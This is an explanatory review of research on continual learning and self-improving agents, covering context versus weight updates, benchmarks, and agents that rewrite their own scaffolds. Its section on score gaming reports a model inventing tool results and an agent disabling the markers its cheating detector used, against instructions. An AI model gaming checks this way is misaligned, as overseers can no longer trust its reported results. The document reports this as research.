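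One cause of a network losing its ability to learn is that some units stop responding. A common type of unit passes on its input when it is positive and outputs 0 otherwise. If training pushes a unit so far that it outputs 0 for every example, its gradient is also 0, and no later gradient step can bring it back. Over many tasks, more units become useless in this way, the weights grow large, and the remaining units become more alike. The Alberta researchers kept the network able to learn by resetting a tiny fraction of the least-used units to new random values throughout training.

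Methods against forgetting can make this problem worse. EWC adds more penalties on changing weights after each finished task. With orthogonal adapters, each task uses up some of the available directions. In a space of 2,560 dimensions, 160 adapters of rank 16 use all of them, and the 161st can't be orthogonal to all the others. Resetting units can instead cause forgetting, because a unit that the current task rarely uses may hold something that an earlier task needs.

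The *Nature* experiments used networks far smaller than a language model, and pre-training may well help a large model keep its plasticity for longer. The number of updates in the experiments is realistic, though. If Cursor ran its five-hour training cycle continuously, Composer would receive about 1,750 updates a year.

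## Context and weight updates compared on the same tasks

Forgetting and loss of plasticity make lasting weight updates risky, so a developer might prefer to keep the weights fixed and rely on context and external memory. Prominent people in AI disagree about whether that would be enough.

### The dispute over learning in the weights

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) called continual learning a "huge bottleneck". He had spent years trying to get language models to do simple text jobs. He rates them five out of ten on such jobs, in a passage quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *dwarkesh patel on continual learning*. An employee who started at that level would improve with months of corrections, but Patel found no comparable way to coach a model.

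In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel also argued that companies' need to pay experts to write out many examples of their reasoning is a sign that the models lack the core of learning. He didn't expect a sudden breakthrough. On the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he wrote that companies would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, and that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years.

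Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. His broader complaint is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", a remark the podcast uses to introduce the interview.

Amodei made the opposing case in an interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He places pre-training somewhere between human evolution and one person's learning, and learning from context somewhere between a person's long-term and short-term learning. He argues that once training has given a model broad skills, a million tokens of context can substitute for days or weeks of a person's reading. He thinks pre-training and learning from context may together be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and will get most of the way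 there even if they are not. He also said Anthropic was working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

Patel objected that models get worse as their contexts fill up. Amodei attributed this to companies training models on shorter contexts than they later offer to users, which he considers an engineering problem. He also said that Claude Code users seldom complain that it lacks a year's familiarity with their codebase. Patel answered that a codebase is a written record of the work, which few other jobs have. Amodei took this as support for his view, because the model learns from reading the codebase what a new engineer takes six months to learn. Both can be right, in which case they disagree about how much of the knowledge used in other jobs, such as video editing, has been written down.

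Transformer quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, calling continual learning the "ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", a puzzle that researchers can't resist, and saying that scaling up present systems will give the same result. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that a model's work yields too little useful data for more than a very small weight update, which is a practical reason to rely on context and memory. But *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning in the weights may be closer than most people assume. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that 2026 would bring a satisfying solution.

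Experiments can test whether a model gains more from the same experience when it is placed in the model's context or used to update its weights, though they can't easily determine how much of a job is written down.

### One model in four environments

Mirtaheri and colleagues, at Apple and UC San Diego, published the most direct comparison of context and weight updates in November 2026. Their small agent worked through 22 bugs in the Python library xarray, 21 tasks in AppWorld's simulated apps, 22 measurements in ScienceWorld's text-based laboratory, and 44 faulty queries to a financial database.

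The context versions replayed the agent's own past attempts in full, with their results, in up to 75,776 tokens. Some kept both successes and failures, and others kept only successes. When the space ran out, some dropped the oldest attempts and others stopped adding new ones. The best version kept only successes and added no more once the space was full.

The weight versions trained a single adapter throughout, using either GRPO, which rewards attempts that beat their group's average, or SDPO, which trains the model to imitate a copy of itself that has seen extra feedback. The table shows the percentage success rate on new tasks, averaged over five task orders.

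| | No learning | SDPO alone | GRPO alone | Best context version | The same with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xarray bugs | 13.4 | 16.8 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 37.6 |
| AppWorld | 57.7 | 44.8 | 61.3 | 78.2 | 74.5 |
| ScienceWorld | 15.6 | 19.2 | 31.8 | 53.2 | 58.1 |
| Financial database | 28.5 | 27.8 | 33.1 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Average | 28.8 | 27.1 | 37.0 | 49.4 | 51.6 |

GRPO clearly taught the model something, since it beat no learning in 19 of the 20 combinations of environment and task order. But it gained 8.2 points, compared with 20.6 for context. If the two gains had added together in full, the combination would have scored 57.6%. It scored 51.6%, so only about a quarter of GRPO's gain remained once the agent also had its past attempts in context.

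The final margin of 2.2 points is uncertain, because the two averages have standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points. GRPO added 6.3 points to the context version that kept failures and stopped adding when full, with gains in all 20 combinations. It added 1.1 to 2.4 points to the other three versions, with gains in 13 or 14 of the 20. In a further test on two larger sets of tasks, it added 6.4 and 4.3 points to the best context version, though the tasks in each set ran in only one order.

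SDPO alone did slightly worse than no learning, mostly because of its results on AppWorld. The comparison with GRPO isn't quite equal, because for each task SDPO had 48 attempts to learn from and took 3 gradient steps, while GRPO had 32 attempts and took 8 steps.

### Fewer searches and fewer checks

The agent with past attempts in context stopped looking up what it already knew. On AppWorld, its documentation searches fell almost to zero. In the last ScienceWorld task of one run, it surveyed its surroundings an average of 1.9 times per attempt and succeeded in all 16 attempts, while the agent trained with GRPO alone surveyed them 5.1 times and succeeded in 5.

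Saving steps mattered a great deal because the researchers limited the number of turns, to 40 on xarray instead of the default 250. Context sharply reduced the share of unfinished attempts, so a looser limit would probably shrink its advantage.

The same habit also made the agent skip useful checks. On the financial database, it increasingly submitted a corrected query without running any query first. Looking up the table names again wastes time, but testing the new query is useful because the query differs each time. A replayed success shows how to finish a task quickly and gives the agent little reason to drop the lookup but keep the test.

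In one AppWorld task, the agent had to split a bill of $119 four ways. With context alone, it asked three roommates for $31.25 each instead of $29.75 and submitted at once. It may have copied the amount from another version of the task, since the benchmark has three versions of each task and $31.25 is a quarter of $125. With context and GRPO, the agent calculated the share and read the requests back before submitting. It passed all 16 attempts, compared with 10 for context alone.

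GRPO rewards whatever distinguishes successful attempts from failed ones, so if checking helps, training makes it more common. On the database, the agent with both context and weight updates at first queried less and less, like the agent with context updates alone, but later went back to querying more often. On xarray, it searched the code less but more often ran the same test before and after an edit. Mirtaheri and colleagues caution that these traces don't prove that the checks caused the extra successes.

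### Why the database favoured GRPO

GRPO alone scored 33.1% on the financial database and the best context version scored 32.7%, a difference within the margins of error. This was the only environment where weight updates did as well as context updates.

One reason is the length of the task sequence. With 44 tasks and 8 gradient steps per task, the adapter received 352 steps, twice as many as on xarray. The context ran out of room, and the version that kept failures and dropped the oldest attempts held fewer than 19 of the 43 earlier tasks by the end. Keeping failures also gave no gain here, with scores of 28.5% and 27.9% against 28.5% without learning. Another reason is probably that success depended more on testing each query than on knowing the database, and context weakened the model's habit of testing.

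The grader caused some of the failures. In the last task of one run, the agent correctly counted 16 gold loans and 154 others. The grader rejected the answer because the larger number didn't come first, although the task hadn't specified an order.

### Separating the adapter from the memory

Mirtaheri and colleagues also retested finished agents with only the adapter or only the memory, on tasks the agents had already seen. On xarray, one agent scored 43.8% with both, 32.1% with the adapter alone and 23.6% with the memory alone. On AppWorld, the memory alone preserved most of the performance, while the adapter alone did worse than no learning. Because the agents had already seen the tasks, these scores may partly reflect memorization.

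They also moved the agents to other environments. Memories from each of the other three environments raised success on xarray but lowered it on AppWorld. An operator who copies one agent's memory to another therefore needs to test the result, even when both agents run on the same model.

### Eight methods and four kinds of change

Harrington, Saxena and colleagues took a less favourable view of learning through text in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026). They tested eight methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B. GEPA, which improves a prompt by trial and error, and ACE, which rewrites a playbook, leave the weights unchanged. The other six are ordinary fine-tuning, SDFT, GRPO, SDPO, cartridges and in-place test-time training.

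| What changes | Test | Better results | Worse results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject | Tool use, then finance, then biology | SDFT ended at or above its starting score on all three | GEPA gained almost 40% on finance and lost nearly all of it after biology |
| Facts | Wikipedia entries that changed between November 2025 and February 2026 | GEPA and GRPO learned some of the changes | SDFT damaged facts that had not changed |
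| Slow trends | Predicting a share price from a company's annual report, 2015 to 2020 | SDFT and cartridges | GRPO, GEPA and ACE did worse on future years |
| The agent's own surroundings | Chains of steps in a copy of Gmail | ACE and fine-tuning both beat no learning | All methods came close to zero with ten steps |

GEPA's loss on finance occurred because the system carried a single prompt from one subject to the next and revised it using only the current subject. Each subject also required its own answer format, and an answer in the wrong format scored zero. An external memory could have kept the finance prompt and brought it back for finance questions. The result is therefore stronger evidence against overwriting a single prompt than against text-based learning in general.

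The share-price test is weak evidence for any method. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, but each year had only 50 test reports, and near the end of the sequence only one future year remained. A score of 62% there is 31 correct answers out of 50, which coin tossing would match or beat about 6% of the time.

In the Gmail test, each step depends on what the agent did before. For example, it might create a label, rename it and then apply it to an email. On three-step chains, the playbook raised Qwen-32B's success rate from 32.4% to 46.5%, and fine-tuning raised Qwen-8B's from 0% to 40.0%. The gains aren't comparable, because the models differ in size and the smaller one was trained on successful runs from a stronger model. The playbook was built from 25 to 30 chains, with no separate test set.

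### Catastrophic memorizing

Most research on continual learning aims to keep models from losing knowledge they already have. Harrington and colleagues describe the opposite problem, catastrophic memorizing, in which a model fails to replace an outdated belief or can't do so without disturbing related facts.

Training a model to stay close to its previous version protects old knowledge, including facts that are now out of date. In this study, SDFT used the model from the previous stage as the teacher. Suppose a town elects a new mayor, and the teacher gives the old mayor's name a probability of 0.8 and the new mayor's name 0.01. Imitating the teacher then pulls the model back towards the old name.

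The comparison used facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia and facts that had stayed the same. A good method should improve on changed facts without getting worse on unchanged ones. On unchanged facts, SDFT fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. GEPA had the highest score on changed facts, at 0.24 in the last period, but fell from 0.32 to 0.26 on unchanged ones. GRPO improved on changed facts by 1.6 points on average without a matching loss on unchanged ones.

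But many of the Wikipedia edits only changed format or wording. The researchers made a cleaner version, using an AI judge to discard such edits and giving partial credit for partly correct answers. The damage to unchanged facts then largely disappeared. SFT (ordinary fine-tuning) and SDFT no longer harmed them, but didn't teach the model the new facts either. GRPO and SDPO scored about 0.22 on changed facts in the last period, compared with 0.17 without training. With 50 test facts, that is two or three more correct answers, and the researchers ran this version only once.

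The comparison may also have been unfair to the trained models. The study lists 500 changed facts for training in each period and another 50 for validation. If the lists don't overlap, the trained models were tested on changes they had never seen, and a model can't learn who one town's new mayor is from news about another town. GEPA's optimiser, however, received rewards on the validation set, so its lead may come from having seen the answers. Methods that imitate an earlier model could plausibly fail to update old beliefs, but this experiment doesn't establish how often they do.

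### Two descriptions of SDPO

The two studies use the name SDPO for different methods. Mirtaheri and colleagues follow the self-distillation method of Hübotter and colleagues. Harrington and colleagues cite the same paper but describe SDPO as "sequential DPO". DPO, or direct preference optimization, trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer the better one. The appendix by Harrington and colleagues describes pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring attempts, with a frozen reference model, and mentions no feedback.

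Yet they also group SDPO with the distillation-based methods. Either the experiments used a preference method under another method's name, or the description is wrong. Their code is public, so somebody could check. Until someone does, combining the SDPO results of the two studies would be a mistake.

### ImprintBench

*Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, presented at ICML 2026, introduces ImprintBench, which measures whether a system can use new information and not only repeat it. The tests draw on news events, changes to open-source software and the histories of individual users, and a program can generate new tests as the world changes.

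The benchmark covers six abilities. In an invented example, a user tells an assistant that she has moved from Leeds to Lisbon. The assistant should be able to say where she lives (acquisition) and stop treating Leeds as her current home (temporal update). It should interpret "the old flat" as her home in Leeds (referential resolution) and infer from the move and general knowledge that she now pays in euros (composition). If she asks for a dentist, it should look in Lisbon without a reminder (implicit relevance). If she asks for her new postcode, it should say that she never gave it (boundary awareness).

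Both retrieval-based and training-based methods failed in systematic ways. The other two studies compared context with weights, but the method that did better in those comparisons could still handle new information badly. Retrieval by similarity, for instance, may not return a note about Lisbon for a question about dentists. Training may not help either, since O'Neill and colleagues found that models could often recite a fact from their weights but not use it.

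### Why the results differ

Fallah and colleagues' experiment with CLaaS had the opposite outcome to Mirtaheri and colleagues', although both used models of similar size. The table lists both alongside the test of new subjects from July.

| | Mirtaheri and colleagues | Fallah and colleagues | Harrington and colleagues, new subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
| What the tasks reward | Knowledge of one environment | One habit, which is following instructions under attack | Three unrelated subjects and answer formats |
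| Experience kept as text | The agent's own attempts, up to 75,776 tokens | Attacks and verdicts, up to 20,000 tokens | One prompt or playbook, revised at each stage |
| Amount of experience | 21 to 44 tasks | 100 scenarios | Three stages of 500 examples |
| Better method | Context, by 12 points over GRPO | SDPO, by 51 points over context | SDFT for keeping skills, GEPA for learning quickly |

The type of task probably explains most of the difference. Text works well for passing on a table name or the steps of a procedure, because the model only has to copy them. A habit that must hold in every situation is harder to pass on by example. Fallah and colleagues' defender and the database agent that needed to test its queries both had to acquire such a habit, and weight updates helped them where past attempts in the context did not. No study has tested this explanation by varying only the type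 of task.

The quality of the text matters too. On AppWorld, replaying only successful attempts scored 78.2%, while replaying both successes and failures scored 62.6%. Both scores are for versions that stopped adding attempts when full. The text that Fallah and colleagues supplied left out the defender's own answers, so it contained no examples of success.

Longer task sequences could change the ranking again. On xarray, the versions that kept failures and stopped adding when full reached that limit after about four tasks. An adapter could keep training on every later task, but the experiments on forgetting give little reason to expect it to retain what it learned from all of them.

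### What small models leave open

Except for the Gmail test, which used a larger model, these trials used models with eight or nine billion weights and turned off their reasoning mode. The dispute between Patel and Amodei is about much larger models that reason at length before they act. Such a model might check its work without being trained to, which would remove the main benefit of GRPO. It would also start with a higher score and have less to gain from either method.

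Larger models may have more trouble with weight updates, however, as Transformer mentions some evidence that forgetting gets worse with model size. Asawa and colleagues tested frontier models, but only with context and memory. Outsiders could run part of the missing comparison with weight updates, since Google lets customers train LoRA adapters for its Gemini models.

Nothing in the trials looks like the solution Douglas predicted for 2026, though companies may have better methods they haven't published. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to gather its own training data and work out which problem it was solving. In all the main comparisons, people chose the tasks, and programs or reference answers supplied the scores. Patel's video editor has no program or reference answer to score her work. The evidence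 that she's improving is that her employer corrects her less often, and somebody would have to turn that into a reward before GRPO could use it.

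## Agents that rewrite their own prompts, tools and code

In most of those comparisons, people wrote the agent's scaffold, often called a harness, and it stayed the same while the agent learned. An agent can also improve by rewriting its scaffold while the model's weights stay fixed. Such a change can affect how the agent works on every task, whereas a skill library adds procedures for particular tasks.

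### The search loop

Most of these systems use some version of the following loop.

```
archive = [(starting agent, its benchmark score)]
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent = choose an agent from the archive
    logs   = records of the parent's attempts at the benchmark
    child  = parent with a change that a model proposes after reading the logs
    score  = result of testing child on the benchmark
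    if child passes the test for keeping it:
        add (child, score) to the archive
return the agent with the highest score
```

The simplest rule is to keep a child only if it scores higher than its parent. Some systems also keep weaker children, because a change that lowers the score now may make a better change possible later.

### Evolving a prompt

GEPA, the prompt optimiser that gained and then lost finance skills in Harrington and colleagues' tests, changes only the prompts. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested it with Qwen3 8B and GPT-4.1 Mini. In each round, the system runs a prompt on a few tasks and collects the model's reasoning, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message. A language model then uses these to rewrite the prompt. If the new prompt scores higher on the same tasks, the system adds it to its pool of candidate prompts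 and tests it on a larger validation set.

GEPA picks which prompt to build on at random, with odds proportional to the number of tasks on which each prompt scores best. Suppose prompt X scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 on three tasks, and prompt Y scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. X is best on two tasks and Y on one, so GEPA picks X two-thirds of the time and Y one-third. Always picking X, which has the higher average, would lose whatever makes Y better on the third task.

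The resulting prompts contain much practical advice. For questions that need two searches, GEPA started with a one-line instruction to produce a query. The evolved prompt includes an instruction to use the second search to find what the first one missed. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question asks about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

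Across six tasks, GEPA beat the reinforcement-learning method GRPO by 6% on average and by up to 20%. GRPO used 24,000 attempts, while GEPA used as few as about 700, up to 35 times fewer. The written feedback probably explains much of this difference. GEPA also more than doubled the gain of the best earlier prompt optimiser, 13% against 5.6%.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with benchmark tests.

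Their system starts with a simple coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each iteration, a separate model reads the agent's logs and describes one improvement, and the agent implements it in its own code. The system keeps every child that can still edit code, which was about half of them. An agent with score $\alpha$ and $n$ working children becomes a parent with a probability proportional to

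$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n}$$

An agent that solves half the tasks and has one child gets a weight of 0.25. An agent that solves 20% and has no children gets 0.05, so the search usually picks the stronger agent. Once the stronger agent has nine children, its weight falls to 0.05 and the search is about equally likely to pick either.

The researchers ran 80 iterations on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in Python projects, and 80 on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet powered the agent on SWE-bench. On Polyglot, Claude made the changes and a smaller model, o3-mini, solved the exercises. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The table also shows three simpler versions of the system.

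| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot, 50 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Keeps only the latest agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The third row matters most for self-improvement. Even when the original agent did all the editing, the SWE-bench score rose by 19 points, nearly two-thirds of the full gain. Letting improved agents do the editing added another 11 points and more than doubled the cost, from about $10,000 to $22,000.

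Many of the changes were ordinary engineering. The system replaced its first editing tool, which could only overwrite a whole file, with one that changes an exact piece of text. Other changes made the agent try a task several times and use another model to choose the best attempt. This takes more computation on each task, and Zhang and colleagues report that the better agents cost more to run.

### Changing the model or the benchmark

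To test whether the loop had only fitted the scaffold to one model's quirks, the researchers ran the improved scaffold with a different model, without rerunning the loop.

| Scaffold evolved on | Model in the test | Starting scaffold (%) | Evolved scaffold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
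| Polyglot, with o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 |

The SWE-bench scaffold transferred very well. The Polyglot scaffold added 16.5 points for o3-mini on the full benchmark but only about one point for either Claude model, so it probably made up for weaknesses that the Claude models didn't have. Zhang and colleagues take both results as evidence of generality, but the Polyglot result seems too weak to support that.

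Transfer between benchmarks was also uneven. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent.

### Editing the improvement procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine has several successors. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the success of all of an agent's descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools while working on a task.

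In Jenny Zhang's original system, the step that reads the logs and decides what to improve was written for coding, and the agent couldn't change it. Her next system, built during an internship at Meta, combines the part that solves tasks and the part that makes improvements into one program that the agent can edit freely (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Hyperagents*). The model's weights remain fixed, and people still choose the tasks and the scoring.

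They tested this on Polyglot, on predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper, and on writing reward functions that train a simulated four-legged robot. The Polyglot run used the same settings as the original, with 80 iterations, and the results were comparable. Scores on the full benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, while the original's rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The scores below are for the other two tasks after 100 iterations, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each is the median of five runs on test problems the agents hadn't seen.

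| | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Improvement procedure that the agent can edit | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| The same system with the procedure fixed | 0.00 | 0.213 |
| Original system, which people adapted to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The new system did not beat the adapted original by a statistically significant margin, but it needed no manual adaptation. The starting score of zero on paper review is misleading because the agent failed only by answering in the wrong format. One agent's saved notes imply that about half the papers in its practice set were accepted, so guessing in the right format would score about 0.5. The gain from better judgement was therefore closer to 0.2 than to 0.7.

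The researchers then tested whether the agents had become better at improving. They froze the improvement procedure and moved the finished agents to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 iterations, the original procedure had produced no gain. The transferred procedure produced a gain of 0.620 on its own and 0.630 together with the task-solving part. Transferring only the task-solving part produced a gain of 0.100.

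Most of what transferred seems to have been good record-keeping. The agents had written a tool to track scores across versions and a memory to store conclusions. One note recorded that version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, that version 64 was more balanced, and that the next version should combine them. The agents' ability to improve did increase, but the original procedure was a weak baseline because it often couldn't get an agent to produce an answer in the right format.

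### Gains per iteration

The table puts the scores on a scale from 0 to 100 and divides each gain by the number of iterations. "Editable" refers to the system from *Hyperagents*.

| System and test | Iterations | Start | Best at the end | Average gain per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | 80 | 20.0 | 50.0 | 0.38 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Polyglot | 80 | 14.0 | 38.0 | 0.30 |
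| Editable, Polyglot | 80 | 14.0 | 34.0 | 0.25 |
| Editable, robot rewards | 100 | 6.0 | 37.2 | 0.31 |
| Editable, paper review | 100 | 0.0 | 71.0 | 0.71 |
| Mathematics grading, transferred procedure frozen | 50 | 0.0 | 63.0 | 1.26 |
| Mathematics grading, transferred procedure still editable | 200 | 0.0 | 64.0 | 0.32 |

On SWE-bench, the Darwin Gödel Machine improved in bursts. Adding a tool for replacing exact text, for example, led to many further improvements. In the lineage of the final best agent, scores fell below the parent agent's at iterations 4 and 56 and then reached new highs, so the search was still finding gains late in the run. When the starting agent made all the changes, the gains tapered off early. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have brought further gains.

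Mathematics grading gives clearer evidence that improvement levels off. Runs with four times as many iterations and a procedure that could still change ended one point higher, well within the margin of error. Agents that began the 200 iterations without transferred experience reached 61.0, so the head start made no significant difference by the end. This may be partly because there was little room left to improve, since a grader people designed for this benchmark scored 67.0.

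### Alternating scaffold changes with training

A better scaffold can't supply an ability that the model lacks. *HarnessX* (2026) reports that weaker models gain the most, and that models reach a "scaffolding ceiling" when they have the right tools and information but can't use them well. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) sorted the failures of Qwen models of two sizes into failures of process, such as getting stuck in a loop, and failures of content. Scaffold changes were meant to remove the process failures, while the content failures remained and became the target for training.

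In *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the logs of an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, then either rewrites the agent's scaffold or trains a LoRA adapter. In all three tests, it started with the scaffold and switched to training when progress stalled.

| Test | Start | Best earlier system | Scaffold changes only | Scaffold changes, then training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
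| Choosing among 191 Chinese criminal charges | 13.5% | 45.0% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Speed of a matrix routine on an H100 chip | 0.105 | 1.292 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data | 0.048 | 0.240 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

The matrix routine comes from the TTT-Discover experiments, and the earlier record of 1.292 corresponds to TTT-Discover's time of 1,161 microseconds. SIA reached 1,017 microseconds with the same base model. Scaffold changes alone barely helped on this task, so training accounts for nearly all of the gain.

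The final 70.1% on criminal charges is weak evidence of performance on new cases, because the model wrote programs to classify the cases and its training reward came from running those programs on the test cases themselves. The gain in noise removal also doesn't support Hebbar and colleagues' claim that weight updates instil knowledge that no scaffold could. It came from two lines of code that round the results to whole numbers and remove negative ones, which anybody could have put in a prompt. The experiments include no version with training alone, and the version with only scaffold changes did not get an equal budget. The paper gives no iteration counts or costs.

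### Which part limits the agent

WHALE provides a fairer comparison, with matched budgets. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *WHALE*, alternate between training the weights $\theta$ under the current scaffold $h$ and searching for a better scaffold for the new weights:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \text{Train}(\theta_k;\, h_k), \qquad h_{k+1} = \text{Search}(h_k;\, \theta_{k+1})$$

In the training phase, the model makes eight attempts at each question and trains on the correct ones. In the search phase, Claude Opus 4.7 writes three new scaffolds per iteration and the system tests each on 256 questions. The agents used Qwen3.5-2B for search questions and mathematics, and Qwen3.5-4B for chess puzzles. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

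| | Search questions | Mathematics | Chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold search only | 38.3 | 0.4 | 19.8 |
| Training only | 38.3 | 15.4 | 22.2 |
| Training and prompt changes | 35.3 | 17.9 | 25.7 |
| Training and scaffold search (WHALE) | 48.3 | 24.8 | 29.8 |

On search questions, the scaffold was the main limit. The starting scaffold returned one short passage per search and stopped after two turns. When asked where the husband of the explorer Octavie Coudreau was born, the agent found his name, searched again and ran out of turns. The evolved scaffold allowed four turns and reminded the model which articles it had already found, and the agent answered correctly in all eight attempts. Scaffold search needed about 6% as many attempts by the small model to match the best result from training, though this count excludes Claude's work.

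In mathematics, the model reasoned at such length that 96% of its answers hit the token limit before they were finished, and no scaffold found by the search prevented this. Training the model cut the share to 31%. A little training also made scaffold search useful. Six search iterations after the first training phase raised the share of readable answers by 3.5 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for 60 iterations without training.

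Long phases of training and scaffold search worked badly. When Kim and colleagues did all the training first and then 60 iterations of scaffold search, the score on the practice problems kept rising, but the test score rose only from 15.4% to 15.6%. The model and the scaffold had each adapted too closely to a version of the other that later changed, or to a small set of questions. Shorter training phases did better, reaching 28.3% in mathematics. A rule that switched phases when progress stopped reached 52.8% on search questions.

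Alternating stopped producing gains before the final cycle. Judging by the number of attempts, WHALE's results peaked after about four of six cycles on search questions and about eight of nine in mathematics. The researchers also chose the best version of each system by its test score, which favours lucky results, and the mathematics test had only 60 problems. *Dual-Loop Agent Specialization* (2026) likewise found that combining the two methods worked best and that scaffold changes alone were competitive when computation was limited, but it used only one training run per setup.

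### Overfitting and score gaming

Choosing the best of many versions by a noisy score exaggerates improvement. If ten agents each have a true success rate of 30%, the luckiest will typically score about 40% on a 50-task test. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search and 30.7% on the full benchmark, so nearly a third of its apparent gain disappeared.

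Information from the benchmark can also leak into the changes. On SWE-bench, the model that suggested improvements saw the private tests for tasks the agent had failed. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found no sign that agents had memorised solutions, and the transfer to Polyglot supports this.

A separate experiment did produce cheating. With a very long context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and result, such as a list of passed tests, without running anything. The researchers ran the loop for 150 iterations to fix this. The scaffold wrote special markers whenever it used a real tool, so the detection program counted a call as invented if the markers appeared in the model's own text.

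One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 through genuine improvements. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes, by removing the code that wrote the markers the detector relied on, so the model could go on inventing tool calls undetected. The agent had been told not to change the markers, and the researchers had hidden the detection code from it. Agents cheated more often when they could see that code.

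All these systems depend on an evaluator that people supply and the agent can't change. This is partly a safeguard, since an agent that could edit its own scoring could easily raise its score. It also limits the method to work that a program or another model can score reliably. Combining training with scaffold changes doesn't remove this dependence. Hebbar and colleagues point out that both then exploit the same evaluator, and the combined system may score well on it but fail when either part changes.

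### Gains that a newer model makes unnecessary

Developers replace their models often, and a scaffold may be built around weaknesses that the next model doesn't have. On Polyglot, the scaffold evolved over 80 iterations raised o3-mini's score to 30.7%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 35.6% with the starting scaffold, so changing the model would have improved the score more than the search did.

The SWE-bench results suggest the opposite. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor with the starting scaffold (19.0% against 20.0%), but it reached 59.5% with the evolved one. Better tools let the newer model use abilities that the poor file editor had limited. It is unclear how much of the gain would remain against a well-made modern scaffold, because the researchers chose to start with a simple one. Zhang and colleagues accept that better models may make some scaffolding unnecessary on current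 coding benchmarks, but they expect components such as external memory, advanced tools and parallel work to remain useful on harder tasks, because a model can't provide these by itself.

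## Whether gains during use can compound without limit

In most experiments so far, the gains from learning during use shrank or stopped after some rounds. The boldest claim about such learning is that a system could instead keep improving without another training run. It would use part of what it learns from its own work to become a better learner, so each gain would make the next one easier.

Deployed systems already learn from their own work, and the agents that could edit their own improvement procedure became somewhat better at improving themselves. The size of each gain relative to the previous one remains uncertain.

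### A model with one ratio

Suppose the first round of learning adds $g$ points, and every later round adds $r$ times as much as the round before. After $n$ rounds the total gain is

$$G_n = g + gr + gr^2 + \dots + gr^{n-1} = g\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r} \qquad (r \neq 1)$$

Let $r$ be the ratio of each round's gain to the previous round's. If the first round adds 10 points and $r$ is 0.6, the next three rounds add 6, 3.6 and 2.16 points, and the total approaches 10/(1 − 0.6) = 25 but never passes it. If $r$ is exactly 1, every round adds 10 points, so the total grows without limit. If $r$ is above 1, each round adds more than the last.

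| Ratio $r$ | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10 | 23.1 | 24.8 | 25.0 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41.0 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | none |
| 1.1 | 10 | 61.1 | 159.4 | 572.7 | none |

Testing whether gains can compound without limit requires a scale with no maximum, such as the length of the tasks a system can complete. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so gains on it must eventually shrink even if the system's ability keeps growing.

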